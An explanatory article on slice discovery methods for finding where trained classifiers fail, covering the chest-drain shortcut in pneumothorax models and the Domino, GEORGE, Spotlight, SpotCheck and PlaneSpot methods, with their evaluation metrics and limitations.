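# Automated slice discovery: finding and describing where trained models fail

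## What slice discovery is and what counts as a correct result

A slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute, such as photographs taken at night or chest X-rays of patients under 30. Slice discovery is the search for error slices, which are slices on which a trained machine-learning model does clearly worse than it does overall. Developers can check the slices they think of in advance if someone has recorded the attribute. Slice discovery methods are algorithms for the harder case where nobody knows beforehand which attribute matters. They return groups of inputs, and a person or a second model then usually describes each group in words.

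A much-cited example comes from radiology. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the X-rays in which it had missed a collapsed lung showed no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then marked whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

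The paper reports results as AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen patient without the disease, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.87 overall, in line with earlier published results. It reached 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. When it flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflects the easier cases. Those cases are also less urgent, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

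Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. The data contain subsets that nobody has labelled, and a good average conceals poor results on some of them. Newer models still have this problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that five of six models did better on images with drains. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained networks on only the smallest lung collapses. When a tube was visible, the best network caught 96.7% of them. Without a tube, none of the eight beat guessing until the networks themselves were retrained for the task.

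Other models show little of this weakness. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports no subgroup in which a network with an overall AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax did meaningfully worse. "Collapsed lungs without a drain" therefore correctly describes where some models fail but not others, so each new model needs its own check.

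### Embeddings, clusters and held-out data

The models in these examples are classifiers, which take an input and return a label. Training sets a classifier's internal numbers using many examples with known correct labels. Developers then test the classifier on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training, because a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on others.

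Slice discovery usually starts from held-out examples and the model's predictions for them. Two photographs of the same scene may differ in nearly every pixel, so most methods convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. Clustering then groups inputs whose embeddings are close. K-means, the simplest common clustering method, places k centre points, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

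Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the X-rays. They took the network's internal representations of each collapsed lung in the test set, ran k-means with two to five clusters, and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster they selected and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Someone looking through both clusters would have had a fair chance of noticing the difference. The same procedure achieved little on a set of bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware affected the model's performance there, with an AUC of 0.98 on images that contained it against 0.91 overall, but it appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

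Later methods use more sophisticated searches. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) automatically recovered the drain shortcut and proposed another that nobody had reported, suggesting that ECG cables play a similar part when models diagnose atelectasis, another lung condition. But an algorithm can only separate examples that the embedding keeps apart. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the label. A scanner setting that causes errors may therefore leave little trace in the network's own embedding.

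One alternative is to use an embedding from another model, very often CLIP. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text and places both in one embedding space, so a photograph of a dog in snow lies near the words "a dog in snow". A method can then find the phrase nearest to a group of pictures, as Domino does.

### The problem stated formally

Write *f* for the trained model and *D* for a set of *n* inputs with their correct labels, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define an error slice as a subset Ψ of *D* that meets two conditions. Its members share a concept that a person can recognise, which is what coherence means here, and the model performs much worse on them than on the rest:

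*p*(*f*, Ψ) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* \ Ψ)

Here *p* is accuracy or another performance measure, and *D* \ Ψ is everything in *D* outside the slice. A slice discovery method receives only *f* and *D*. It returns a ranked list of groups, which should match the model's real error slices.

Testing a slice discovery method needs a numerical definition of "much worse." *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires a model to perform worse inside the slice than outside it by more than a margin ε, set at ten percentage points of accuracy for the models trained in the paper. It counts a slice as found if, in at least one group the method returns, the share of examples belonging to the slice exceeds a threshold β.

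Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a user study of people working with such tools, measure the shortfall against the whole of *D*:

performance gap = accuracy on *D* − accuracy on the inputs that match the description

They call a description correct when this gap exceeds a chosen threshold, for instance 20 percentage points. Because *D* includes the slice, the gap is smaller than the difference between the slice and the rest of the data. If the slice makes up a fraction *s* of the data, the gap equals (1 − *s*) times that difference. The two are nearly equal for a slice of 2%, but the gap is only half the difference when the slice makes up half the data.

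Low accuracy and coherence are each easy to achieve alone. A random handful of the model's errors has an accuracy of 0% but is not coherent. "Photographs taken outdoors" is coherent, but the model may do no worse on it than on other images. Coherence depends on what a person recognises, so it cannot be calculated the way accuracy can. Plumb and colleagues observe that no one can realistically list every coherent subset of a real dataset and check each one. The complete list of a model's error slices is therefore normally unknown, and so is the number that a method has missed.

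### Why error slices arise

From a survey of published failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues draw three common causes: rare inputs, misleading correlations and wrong labels.

A model learns little about inputs that are rare in its training data. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in the longer published version of the hidden-stratification paper, show this with a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, sorted into 20 broad classes of five kinds each. When they trained a network on only the broad classes and removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. A developer might dismiss the smaller drop in accuracy on marine mammals as a whole, from 69% to 65%.

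A misleading correlation caused the failure in the chest-drain case. If drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together, a model can score well by detecting drains. It then tends to fail when only one is present, which creates two error slices. The model misses collapsed lungs in X-rays without a drain, and it raises false alarms on X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung. Skin-cancer models have failed in the same way, because dermatologists draw on suspicious spots with a surgical marker and the models learned to rely on the ink.

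Wrong labels do damage when they cluster in one kind of example. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or an automatic labelling rule may work for only one brand of scanner. In the photograph experiment, random errors in the labels of mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, while the same treatment of dolphin labels lowered accuracy on dolphins by only five points. If the test labels are also wrong, some apparent failures are correct answers marked as mistakes.

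Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add another cause, features that are hard to see. One hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The remedy depends on the cause. More pictures of dolphins will help if dolphins are rare in the data, but more X-rays from the same hospital will also contain more drains, and new images won't correct a faulty labelling rule.

### The found group, the described set and new data

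A slice discovery method returns particular images. Somebody then describes them, and the description also fits many other images. A developer needs to know how often the model is right on all the images that fit, which requires testing the model on matching images that nobody used to find or describe the slice.

Plumb and colleagues give an example that shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors returns the 100 mistakes as a group. A reviewer sees a zebra and a person in every one and writes "zebras with people".

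| | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group the method returned | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All photographs that match the description | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| New sample of matching photographs | 200 | about 180 | about 90% |

The description fits the found group perfectly and the group is highly coherent, but the description may still be useless as a statement of where the model fails. If the model is right on 90% of all zebra photographs, the performance gap is zero. The group's accuracy is 0% because the selection kept the errors and left out 900 correct predictions. Johnson and colleagues regard this as a natural result of how the tools work, since designers built the tools to return groups with many errors.

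Chance is a second source of distortion, even for a method that does not pick out errors inside a group. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 100 groups of 20 photographs, about four of the groups will show an accuracy of 75% or lower by chance alone, and a search for the worst groups will report them.

Held-out data solve neither problem. Methods generally do run on examples the model never saw in training, but once the search has used those examples, they are no longer a neutral test of what it found. The same difficulty arises in medicine, when researchers look for a subgroup of patients who benefit from a drug. *Chiseling* (2025) calls using the same data to find and judge a subgroup the fundamental challenge of that field. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts such "double dipping" with "honest" estimates, which use separate data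 and so have a smaller sample. In its simulations, the search uses 1,000 individuals and the honest estimate uses another 500.

With new data, somebody also has to decide which examples match the description, and even "no chest drain" can be hard to judge reliably. Pedersen and colleagues used automatic drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. When they checked five images themselves, three labelled "no drain" contained one. They found drains in 63% of the collapsed lungs in their test set, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported 80% for a test set from the same collection.

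### What a true description is good for

Johnson and colleagues imagine a company whose self-driving car misses stop signs in snow. If the company knows this, it can send test cars to snowy regions to collect more pictures, or delay the launch there. If the description of the failure is false, the company wastes money, and retraining on snow may even make the model worse elsewhere. A true description matters more to some users than to others. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports a search that suggested an image classifier has trouble recognising racing cars, which would matter a lot to a sports broadcaster showing Formula 1.

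A description needs to meet a higher standard for deciding when not to use a model than for guiding data collection. For that decision, both its error rate and its error coverage matter. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines a group's error rate as the share of its members that the model gets wrong, and its error coverage as the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the group. A rule based on a description with a 95% error rate and 1% error coverage is safe but changes almost nothing. A description that includes every input covers every error, but a rule based on it would mean never using the model.

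Most real cases lie between these extremes. Singla and colleagues found that a standard image classifier misclassified 30.9% of purses overall, but 41.8% of those without a visible buckle, and that this group accounted for 64% of the errors on purses. The group therefore contained about 47% of the purses. A rule to withhold the model's answer whenever no buckle is visible would reject nearly half of all purses, even though the model classified about 58% of those correctly. The error rate on the remainder would still be 21%. An engineer could use the description to choose pictures to add to the training set, but it makes a poor rule for when to trust the model.

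A rule against using the collapsed-lung network on X-rays without a drain would exclude the patients a doctor most needs to find, so that description is better used to repair the network. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports one attempt at repair, which left out every image with a drain so that the models could not rely on drains. The models reached AUCs above 0.94, but this figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 0.77 because the patients and the type of X-ray were different.

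## Domino: clustering errors and matching them to phrases

Domino takes a classifier's predictions on held-out examples, groups the examples where errors concentrate, and picks a phrase from a long list to describe each group. Much of its design comes from two earlier methods, GEORGE and Spotlight, which returned groups of examples that people had to name themselves.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which takes each example's embedding from the last hidden layer of the classifier under study. It clusters the embeddings within each class, choosing the number of clusters automatically, and then trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds in which 95% of the birds appear against the matching background, this raised accuracy on the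 worst combination of bird and background from 63.3% to 76.2%.

The classifier's own features are a good place to look for errors because the final layer receives nothing else. If two kinds of picture within a class had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, so a difference in accuracy implies that the features differ at least somewhat. They may not differ enough to be useful. On a set of celebrity portraits, a hair-colour classifier was right on only 40.3% of blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. GEORGE put most of them into one cluster, but only about 14% of the pictures in that cluster showed men. Someone looking through it would have seen mostly women and had little reason to describe it as "blond men". When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered embeddings from BiT, a general-purpose image network pretrained on a very large photo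 collection, the share of men in the matching cluster rose to 93%.

The results on skin lesions were more useful. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with patches from those without, and in 70% of runs it also split the patch-free images in two. In one of these two clusters, at least 77% of the images showed biopsied lesions, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on images without patches, and 0.875 on the biopsied lesions. The researchers could name this last group because the dataset recorded which lesions were biopsied.

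Spotlight, by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, skips the clustering and searches directly for a region of the embedding space where the loss is high. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. A spotlight has a centre *μ* and a precision *τ*, and gives an example with embedding *x*ᵢ the weight

*k*ᵢ = max(1 − *τ*‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*‖², 0)

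The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance that depends on *τ*. The algorithm adjusts *μ* and *τ* to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a minimum. Without that minimum, the best spotlight would cover only the example with the highest loss. For images, the minimum was 2% of the dataset. To find a second region, the algorithm lowers the loss of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

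On a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, successive spotlights contained profile views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. On product reviews, the list of the most over-represented words in the first spotlight began "que, est, como", so the model was obviously failing on reviews in Spanish. On chest X-rays, which were harder to interpret, d'Eon and colleagues recognised one group with a letter "R" at the side of the image and another with very high contrast but, not being radiologists, could not tell what the images in each of the other groups had in common.

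### How Domino forms its groups

In the first of its three steps, Domino computes an embedding for every held-out example. For photographs it uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. CLIP is likely to represent specialised medical data poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained equivalent models, one on 89,651 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and another on 6,254 EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) paired with neurologists' reports. Because the embeddings come from a separate model, Domino needs only the classifier's predictions and can audit a system without access to its internals.

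The second step fits a mixture model. A mixture model treats the data as if each example had come from one of several hidden groups, and works out what those groups must look like. Each of Domino's groups has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. The algorithm looks for the groups that give this log-likelihood its highest value:

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) · P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ

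- *i* runs over the examples and *j* over the groups.
- P(*S*ⱼ) is the share of the data that belongs to group *j*.
- *z*ᵢ is the embedding of example *i*, and P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) measures how typical it is of group *j*, using a bell curve with a centre and a spread in each dimension.
- *y*ᵢ is the correct label, and P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is how common that label is in group *j*.
- *ŷ*ᵢ is the classifier's prediction, and P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is how common that prediction is in group *j*.
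- γ (gamma) is the weight on labels and predictions relative to the embedding.
- φ stands for everything the fit has to estimate, namely the groups' shares, centres, spreads, and label and prediction frequencies.

The inner sum adds up how well each group accounts for example *i*, and the outer sum adds the logarithms of these totals to give one score for the whole dataset. Expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure, raises the score by alternating between two steps. It estimates the probability that each example belongs to each group, then recalculates each group from its likely members. This resembles k-means, except that an example can belong partly to several groups.

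An invented example shows what gamma does. A bird detector wrongly predicts "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky, which could belong to either of two equally large groups. The photograph's embedding is 20 times more typical of group A. In group A, half of all the pictures lack a bird and the detector predicts "bird" for half of all the pictures, so the label and prediction terms multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In group B, both proportions are 90%, which gives 0.81. With gamma at 0, only appearance counts, and the odds favor group A by 20 to 1. With gamma at 1, they still favor A by about 6 to 1. With gamma at 10, the value used in the paper's experiments, they favor B by more than 6,000 to 1.

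A high gamma groups errors of the same type but may mix pictures that look nothing alike. A low gamma gives groups that look alike, but the classifier may do well on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower gamma when the groups seem incoherent and raise it when the classifier is not failing on them. Without this weight, the embedding term would tend to dominate, because it combines evidence from up to 256 dimensions, while the label and the prediction contribute one term each. The researchers met a similar problem when they added the loss to the embedding as one more number, and ordinary clustering often missed the error slices.

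Domino differs from Spotlight mainly in modelling the label and the prediction separately. A false alarm and a miss can have the same loss, so Spotlight may group them together, whereas Domino tends to keep them apart. Domino's fit starts from groups that each contain almost entirely one type of outcome, such as false alarms or correct detections. It fits 25 groups and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of correct labels. This ranking can miss a group whose errors cancel out. If a group contained equal numbers of birds and empty skies and the detector got every one wrong, the two mixes would be identical and the group would rank last.

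### From a group to a phrase

The third step needs a list of candidate phrases. For photographs of objects, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of ___". For portraits, they wrote about thirty templates, had a language model fill in the blanks, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. The medical lists contain text from doctors' reports, with 159,830 entries for chest X-rays and 41,258 for EEGs.

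Domino averages the embeddings of a group's members, weighted by how strongly each one belongs. It then subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class and returns the phrase that best matches what is left:

chosen phrase = the *t* with the highest value of *e*(*t*) · (*s* − *c*)

Here *e*(*t*) is the embedding of phrase *t*, *s* is the average of the group, and *c* is the average of the class. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding the results.

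Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for "car", "indoors" and "snow". (Real embeddings have hundreds, and single positions rarely have such a clear meaning.) The average embedding is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) for all cars and (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) for a group of cars that the classifier missed. Subtracting the first from the second leaves (0, 0.3, 0).

| Phrase | Embedding | Match with the group average | Match after subtraction |
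|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a car | (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| a photo of a steering wheel | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| a photo of snow | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, the best match is "a photo of a car", which is unhelpful because it describes the cars the classifier recognised equally well. After the subtraction, the best match is "a photo of a steering wheel", which suggests that the pictures in the group were taken from inside the car.

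The same subtraction can also produce a false description. If the list contains "a photo of a kitchen", with the embedding (0, 1, 0), that phrase scores 0.30 and ranks above the steering wheel phrase, although no picture in the group shows a kitchen. A phrase scores high when its embedding points in the direction in which the group differs from its class, whether or not the phrase is true of the pictures. The step also returns a phrase for every group, even one whose members have nothing in common.

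In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues applied Domino to a popular image classifier acting as a car detector. The classifier made 155 mistakes on 50,000 photographs, though some of these were cars that the dataset had mislabelled. Domino returned a group of 15 images whose top phrases suggested car interiors, and other groups that showed off-road driving, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, but a sixth group was incoherent.

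### The test on 1,235 classifiers

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained classifiers with planted error slices, because checking that a few groups look sensible cannot show how many slices a method misses. In one example from their walkthrough, they selected 30,000 celebrity portraits so that eyeglasses and neckties usually appeared together, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly answered "no tie" for 99.1% of all people without a tie, but for only about half of the people without a tie who wore glasses. Domino then had to find this known slice, "glasses but no tie", without access to the eyeglasses labels.

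The researchers repeated this with three kinds of planted slice, one for each common cause of real error slices. For rare slices, they reduced one subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. For correlation slices, they selected data so that the label had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute. For mislabelled slices, they corrupted 1% to 30% of the labels in one subclass. They kept only the classifiers that met their ten-point margin for an error slice. The full test had 1,235 settings, each with its own dataset, classifier and slice.

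| Data | Rare | Correlation | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The main measure is precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. In the necktie example, all ten people wore glasses and no tie, so the score was 100%. The researchers fitted Domino on one part of the held-out data and scored it on another, so a good result doesn't depend on having seen the test images. The measure is still lenient, because it uses whichever returned group best fits the planted slice, and a real user would have no way to know which group that is. A group can also get a perfect score while leaving out most of the slice, since only ten images count.

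Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than any earlier method. It missed the rest even though every planted slice was clear enough for a dataset to have labels for it. Rare slices and weakly planted ones were generally the hardest to find. It may be unfair to count some of the failures as misses, because a trained classifier can have other, unplanned error slices that Domino may have reported instead.

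To deal with this, the researchers also simulated classifiers. They drew predictions at random, with more errors inside the planted slice, so that no other coherent error slice was likely to exist. In these tests the cross-modal embeddings were better than embeddings that had never seen text:

| Data | Precision-at-10 with text-trained embedding | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.57 (CLIP) | about 0.48 (BiT) |
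| Chest X-rays | 0.77 | 0.70 (BiT) |
| EEG | 0.70 | 0.53 |

On classifiers actually trained to recognise things in photographs, however, CLIP did no better than BiT. Both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points, which is evidence against using those features, as GEORGE and Spotlight did. The benefit on these models came from using a strong outside embedding, and learning from text added nothing measurable to the search itself. The main reason to use CLIP for photographs is therefore the third step, because BiT can't match clusters to phrases.

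The mixture model's advantage also depended on the kind of slice. When every method received the same embeddings, Domino scored 0.64 on rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next best method. On correlation slices, Domino lost to a baseline that used no embeddings and only sorted examples into correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. This sorting can work when one of those groups closely matches the error slice, as it would if nearly all the necktie detector's false alarms were people in glasses. Correlation slices made up 706 of the 1,235 settings, so sorting by outcome is worth trying first in more than half of the cases tested.

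### How often the phrase was right

For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues checked where Domino ranked the planted slice's name, or a dictionary synonym for it, among thousands of phrases.

| Planted slice | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Mislabelled | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino ranks the slice's name first among thousands of phrases more than a third of the time, which is far better than chance. Still, in about six cases out of ten, the first phrase is not the slice's name. Reading ten phrases helps, but someone then has to decide which one is right, and in about half of the cases none of them is. For X-rays and EEGs, the researchers showed selected examples instead of computing these figures.

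The phrases did worse when another group used them, in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023).

On Waterbirds, one of Domino's descriptions mentioned "coast guards", but no photograph in that slice showed any. On a set of faces, Domino returned slices from the most common ethnic group and missed the minorities on which the classifier did worse. Domino found some but not all of the right slices when the test images differed from the training images.

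### What named slices cannot test

Researchers can plant a slice only if a dataset already has labels for it, so every slice in the test had a name before Domino started. In the photographs, the name was often a common noun or a listed attribute such as "eyeglasses", which is the kind of phrase the candidate lists contain. Real error slices may have no name or take a sentence to explain, such as a particular combination of angle, lighting and background. The success rate on named slices is weak evidence of how well Domino would handle these, and that rate doesn't measure what share of a real model's failures have names.

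The test does not penalise false reports either. Domino gets full credit if it returns one group that matches the planted slice and several meaningless ones, but a developer would have to investigate all of them. In the test, a phrase that correctly names the planted slice always describes a real failure, because the researchers had already confirmed that the classifier does badly on the whole slice. Outside the test, a phrase could be as misleading as "zebras with people" was in the earlier example. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not collect new images to check whether the phrases were accurate, and they left studies with users to future work.

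Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) ran into the first of these limits when they adapted Domino's clustering to chest X-rays in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They added radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each image to the embedding. In one test, they planted a failure on X-rays taken from the side. Precision-at-10 was 0.62 with images alone and 0.91 with the technical data alone, but the technical data recorded the direction of the X-ray, so the input in effect contained the answer. With mislabelled slices, only three of the seven embeddings they tried did better than a baseline with no clustering.

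They find words without a phrase list, by looking for those that appear more often in the reports and technical data of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients with the same label. For a failure planted on X-rays with medical devices, this method returned words such as "tube" and "line". For one planted on frontal X-rays, it returned "portable". Radiologists would find "portable" useful because they know that portable machines take X-rays from the front, but other readers might conclude that the machine was at fault.

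### Slice discovery on real medical models

Without planted slices, researchers have to work out for themselves what a group means. *Slicing Through Bias* investigates why classifiers detect collapsed lungs with different accuracy in men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. It uses a relative of Domino that clusters the classifier's own features and does not generate phrases. The resulting groups led the researchers to chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. In one collection, drains appeared in 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without a collapsed lung. When the researchers rebalanced the test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

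To check the suspected ECG-cable shortcut for atelectasis, the researchers labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst groups. Among patients without the disease, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. A classifier that treats cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern. Slice discovery produced the hypothesis and saved labelling work, and people described the pattern in words. For the drains, the rebalanced test then checked the hypothesis separately, which no slice discovery method does by itself.

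Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a simplified Domino to chest X-rays and skin lesions. They left out the phrases, and also the correct labels, so that a hospital could sort new patients into groups before knowing their diagnoses. They formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. As they raised gamma, the differences in accuracy between groups grew before the groups became noticeably less coherent, so a moderate setting sacrificed little coherence. On skin lesions, they found a group of 738 images on which the classifier was right 5% of the time. Only 17 of those images were malignant, so nearly all of the roughly 700 errors were false alarms.

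A later, larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), examined a classifier that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups, but only from 80% to about 95% across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, age and the direction of the X-ray. To describe the discovered groups, the researchers checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in each one. For seven of the 15, the description was wholly or partly "unknown", even though the X-ray collection is one of the most thoroughly annotated available.

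In the group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, the classifier flagged 98% of the patients with an enlarged heart and cleared only 2% of those without one. The only description the researchers found for this group was "positive predictions". Domino uses predictions to form its groups, so it can collect the images that the classifier flags. Accuracy in such a group is roughly the share of flagged patients who are really ill, which was 61% here. This figure indicates how far to trust the classifier's positive predictions, but it does not identify a kind of patient.

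Other descriptions named a type of patient, but the classifier did not do unusually badly on that type in general. In a group described as men with a high body mass index, it caught only 10% of the enlarged hearts, and the researchers suggest that doctors should check patients with these characteristics themselves. But it caught 48% among all men in the test set and 47% among all patients with a body mass index over 40, against 47% overall. Neither figure is specifically for men with a high body mass index, but they give no sign that these patients are at special risk. The researchers made a second set of groups with a medical version of CLIP. In one described as "older patients", the classifier caught 17%, but it caught 45% among all patients over 60. The classifier did badly on the groups in fresh images, so the failures were not an accident of the search. The descriptions were much too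 broad, and a rule to recheck everyone over 60 would cover more than half of the test set.

The choice of embedding also affected which failures received a description. No group was linked to lung disease with ordinary CLIP, but four were with the medical version, while the link to body mass index disappeared. Accuracy differed between groups by about the same amount with both embeddings. A description may therefore depend as much on what the embedding represents well as on what causes the errors.

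Bissoto and colleagues noticed pacemakers in many images of one group, on which the classifier was 76% accurate. They retrained the classifier to do better on that group, without using pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so chance could account for much of the gain.

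Some failures may have no visible attribute to describe. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups X-rays by the balance between coarse shapes and fine texture, which depends partly on the scanner and how the image was processed. Across four public collections, disease classifiers' performance varied more between these groups than between random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. The classifiers often, though not always, did worst on images with an unusual balance. Neither the look of the images nor the patients' demographics readily explained the differences, so a search through phrases would probably not have found an accurate description. A hospital could still measure the balance in each new X-ray and send the unusual ones to a radiologist.

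## SpotCheck: testing discovery methods on models with planted failures

The test of Domino could measure misses but not false alarms, because a returned group that matches no planted slice may still be a real weakness. Counting false alarms requires a complete list of the model's error slices. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates artificial images, to make such a list possible.

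### Planting every failure

SpotCheck images contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. The objects can be blue or orange, solid or striped, normal-sized or small, and the background can be white or grey, plain or speckled. Six to eight of these features vary within a dataset. A standard image network learns to detect whether an image contains a square, and the researchers plant one to three error slices in the network. Each slice is defined by five to seven features, for example "an orange striped square, with text, on a speckled background".

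SpotCheck plants a slice by giving the wrong label to every training image that fits the slice's definition. All the test labels are correct. The trained networks were right on 99% of the images outside the planted slices and on almost none of those inside, which left few other errors that could form a slice.

A complete list of failing slices can be written in more than one way. Suppose a network fails on every image that has a circle or a grey background. "Images with a circle" and "grey images without a circle" cover these failures exactly, but so do "grey images" and "white images with a circle". A method could return one correct pair and score zero against the other. SpotCheck avoids this by making any two planted slices differ on at least two features that both definitions mention. Slices in real models may not differ in this way, so the same failures can have more than one correct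 description.

### Counting hits and false alarms

For a returned group *G* and a true slice *S*, the precision is the share of the group that lies in the slice:

precision = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|

A group belongs to a slice if its precision is at least 0.8. A slice counts as covered if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Then:

discovery rate = covered slices / all true slices

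false discovery rate = groups that belong to no true slice / all groups counted

As an invented example, take a model with two error slices, A with 100 images and B with 50. A method returns these groups, with no image in more than one:

| Group | Images | From A | From B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | belongs to A (0.90) |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 10 | belongs to neither (0.25) |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 18 | belongs to B (0.90) |
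| 4 | 45 | 40 | 0 | belongs to A (0.89) |

Groups 1 and 4 together hold 85 of A's 100 images, so A is covered. Group 3 holds only 18 of B's 50, so B is not. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/4.

The coverage requirement guards against descriptions that are too narrow. Plumb and colleagues point to published examples in which Domino was supposed to find "people wearing glasses" and "smiling people" but returned men wearing glasses and smiling women. Such groups can get a perfect precision-at-10, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model is biased by gender.

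Two scoring choices keep the false discovery rate low. The researchers count groups down a method's ranked list only until the method reaches its final discovery rate, and they exclude models on which it found nothing. A user who doesn't know where to stop reading the list would probably see more false alarms than the published rates suggest.

### PlaneSpot

The same paper introduces a discovery method called PlaneSpot. Most earlier methods look for clusters among embeddings with a hundred or more dimensions, although clustering is generally easier in fewer. PlaneSpot works in four steps:

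1. It takes the classifier's own features, from the last hidden layer, for all test images of one class.
2. It compresses them into a two-dimensional map with scvis, a program written to separate types of cells in biological data. Images with similar features land near each other.
3. It adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, multiplied by a small weight.
4. It fits a mixture model, chooses the number of clusters automatically, and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

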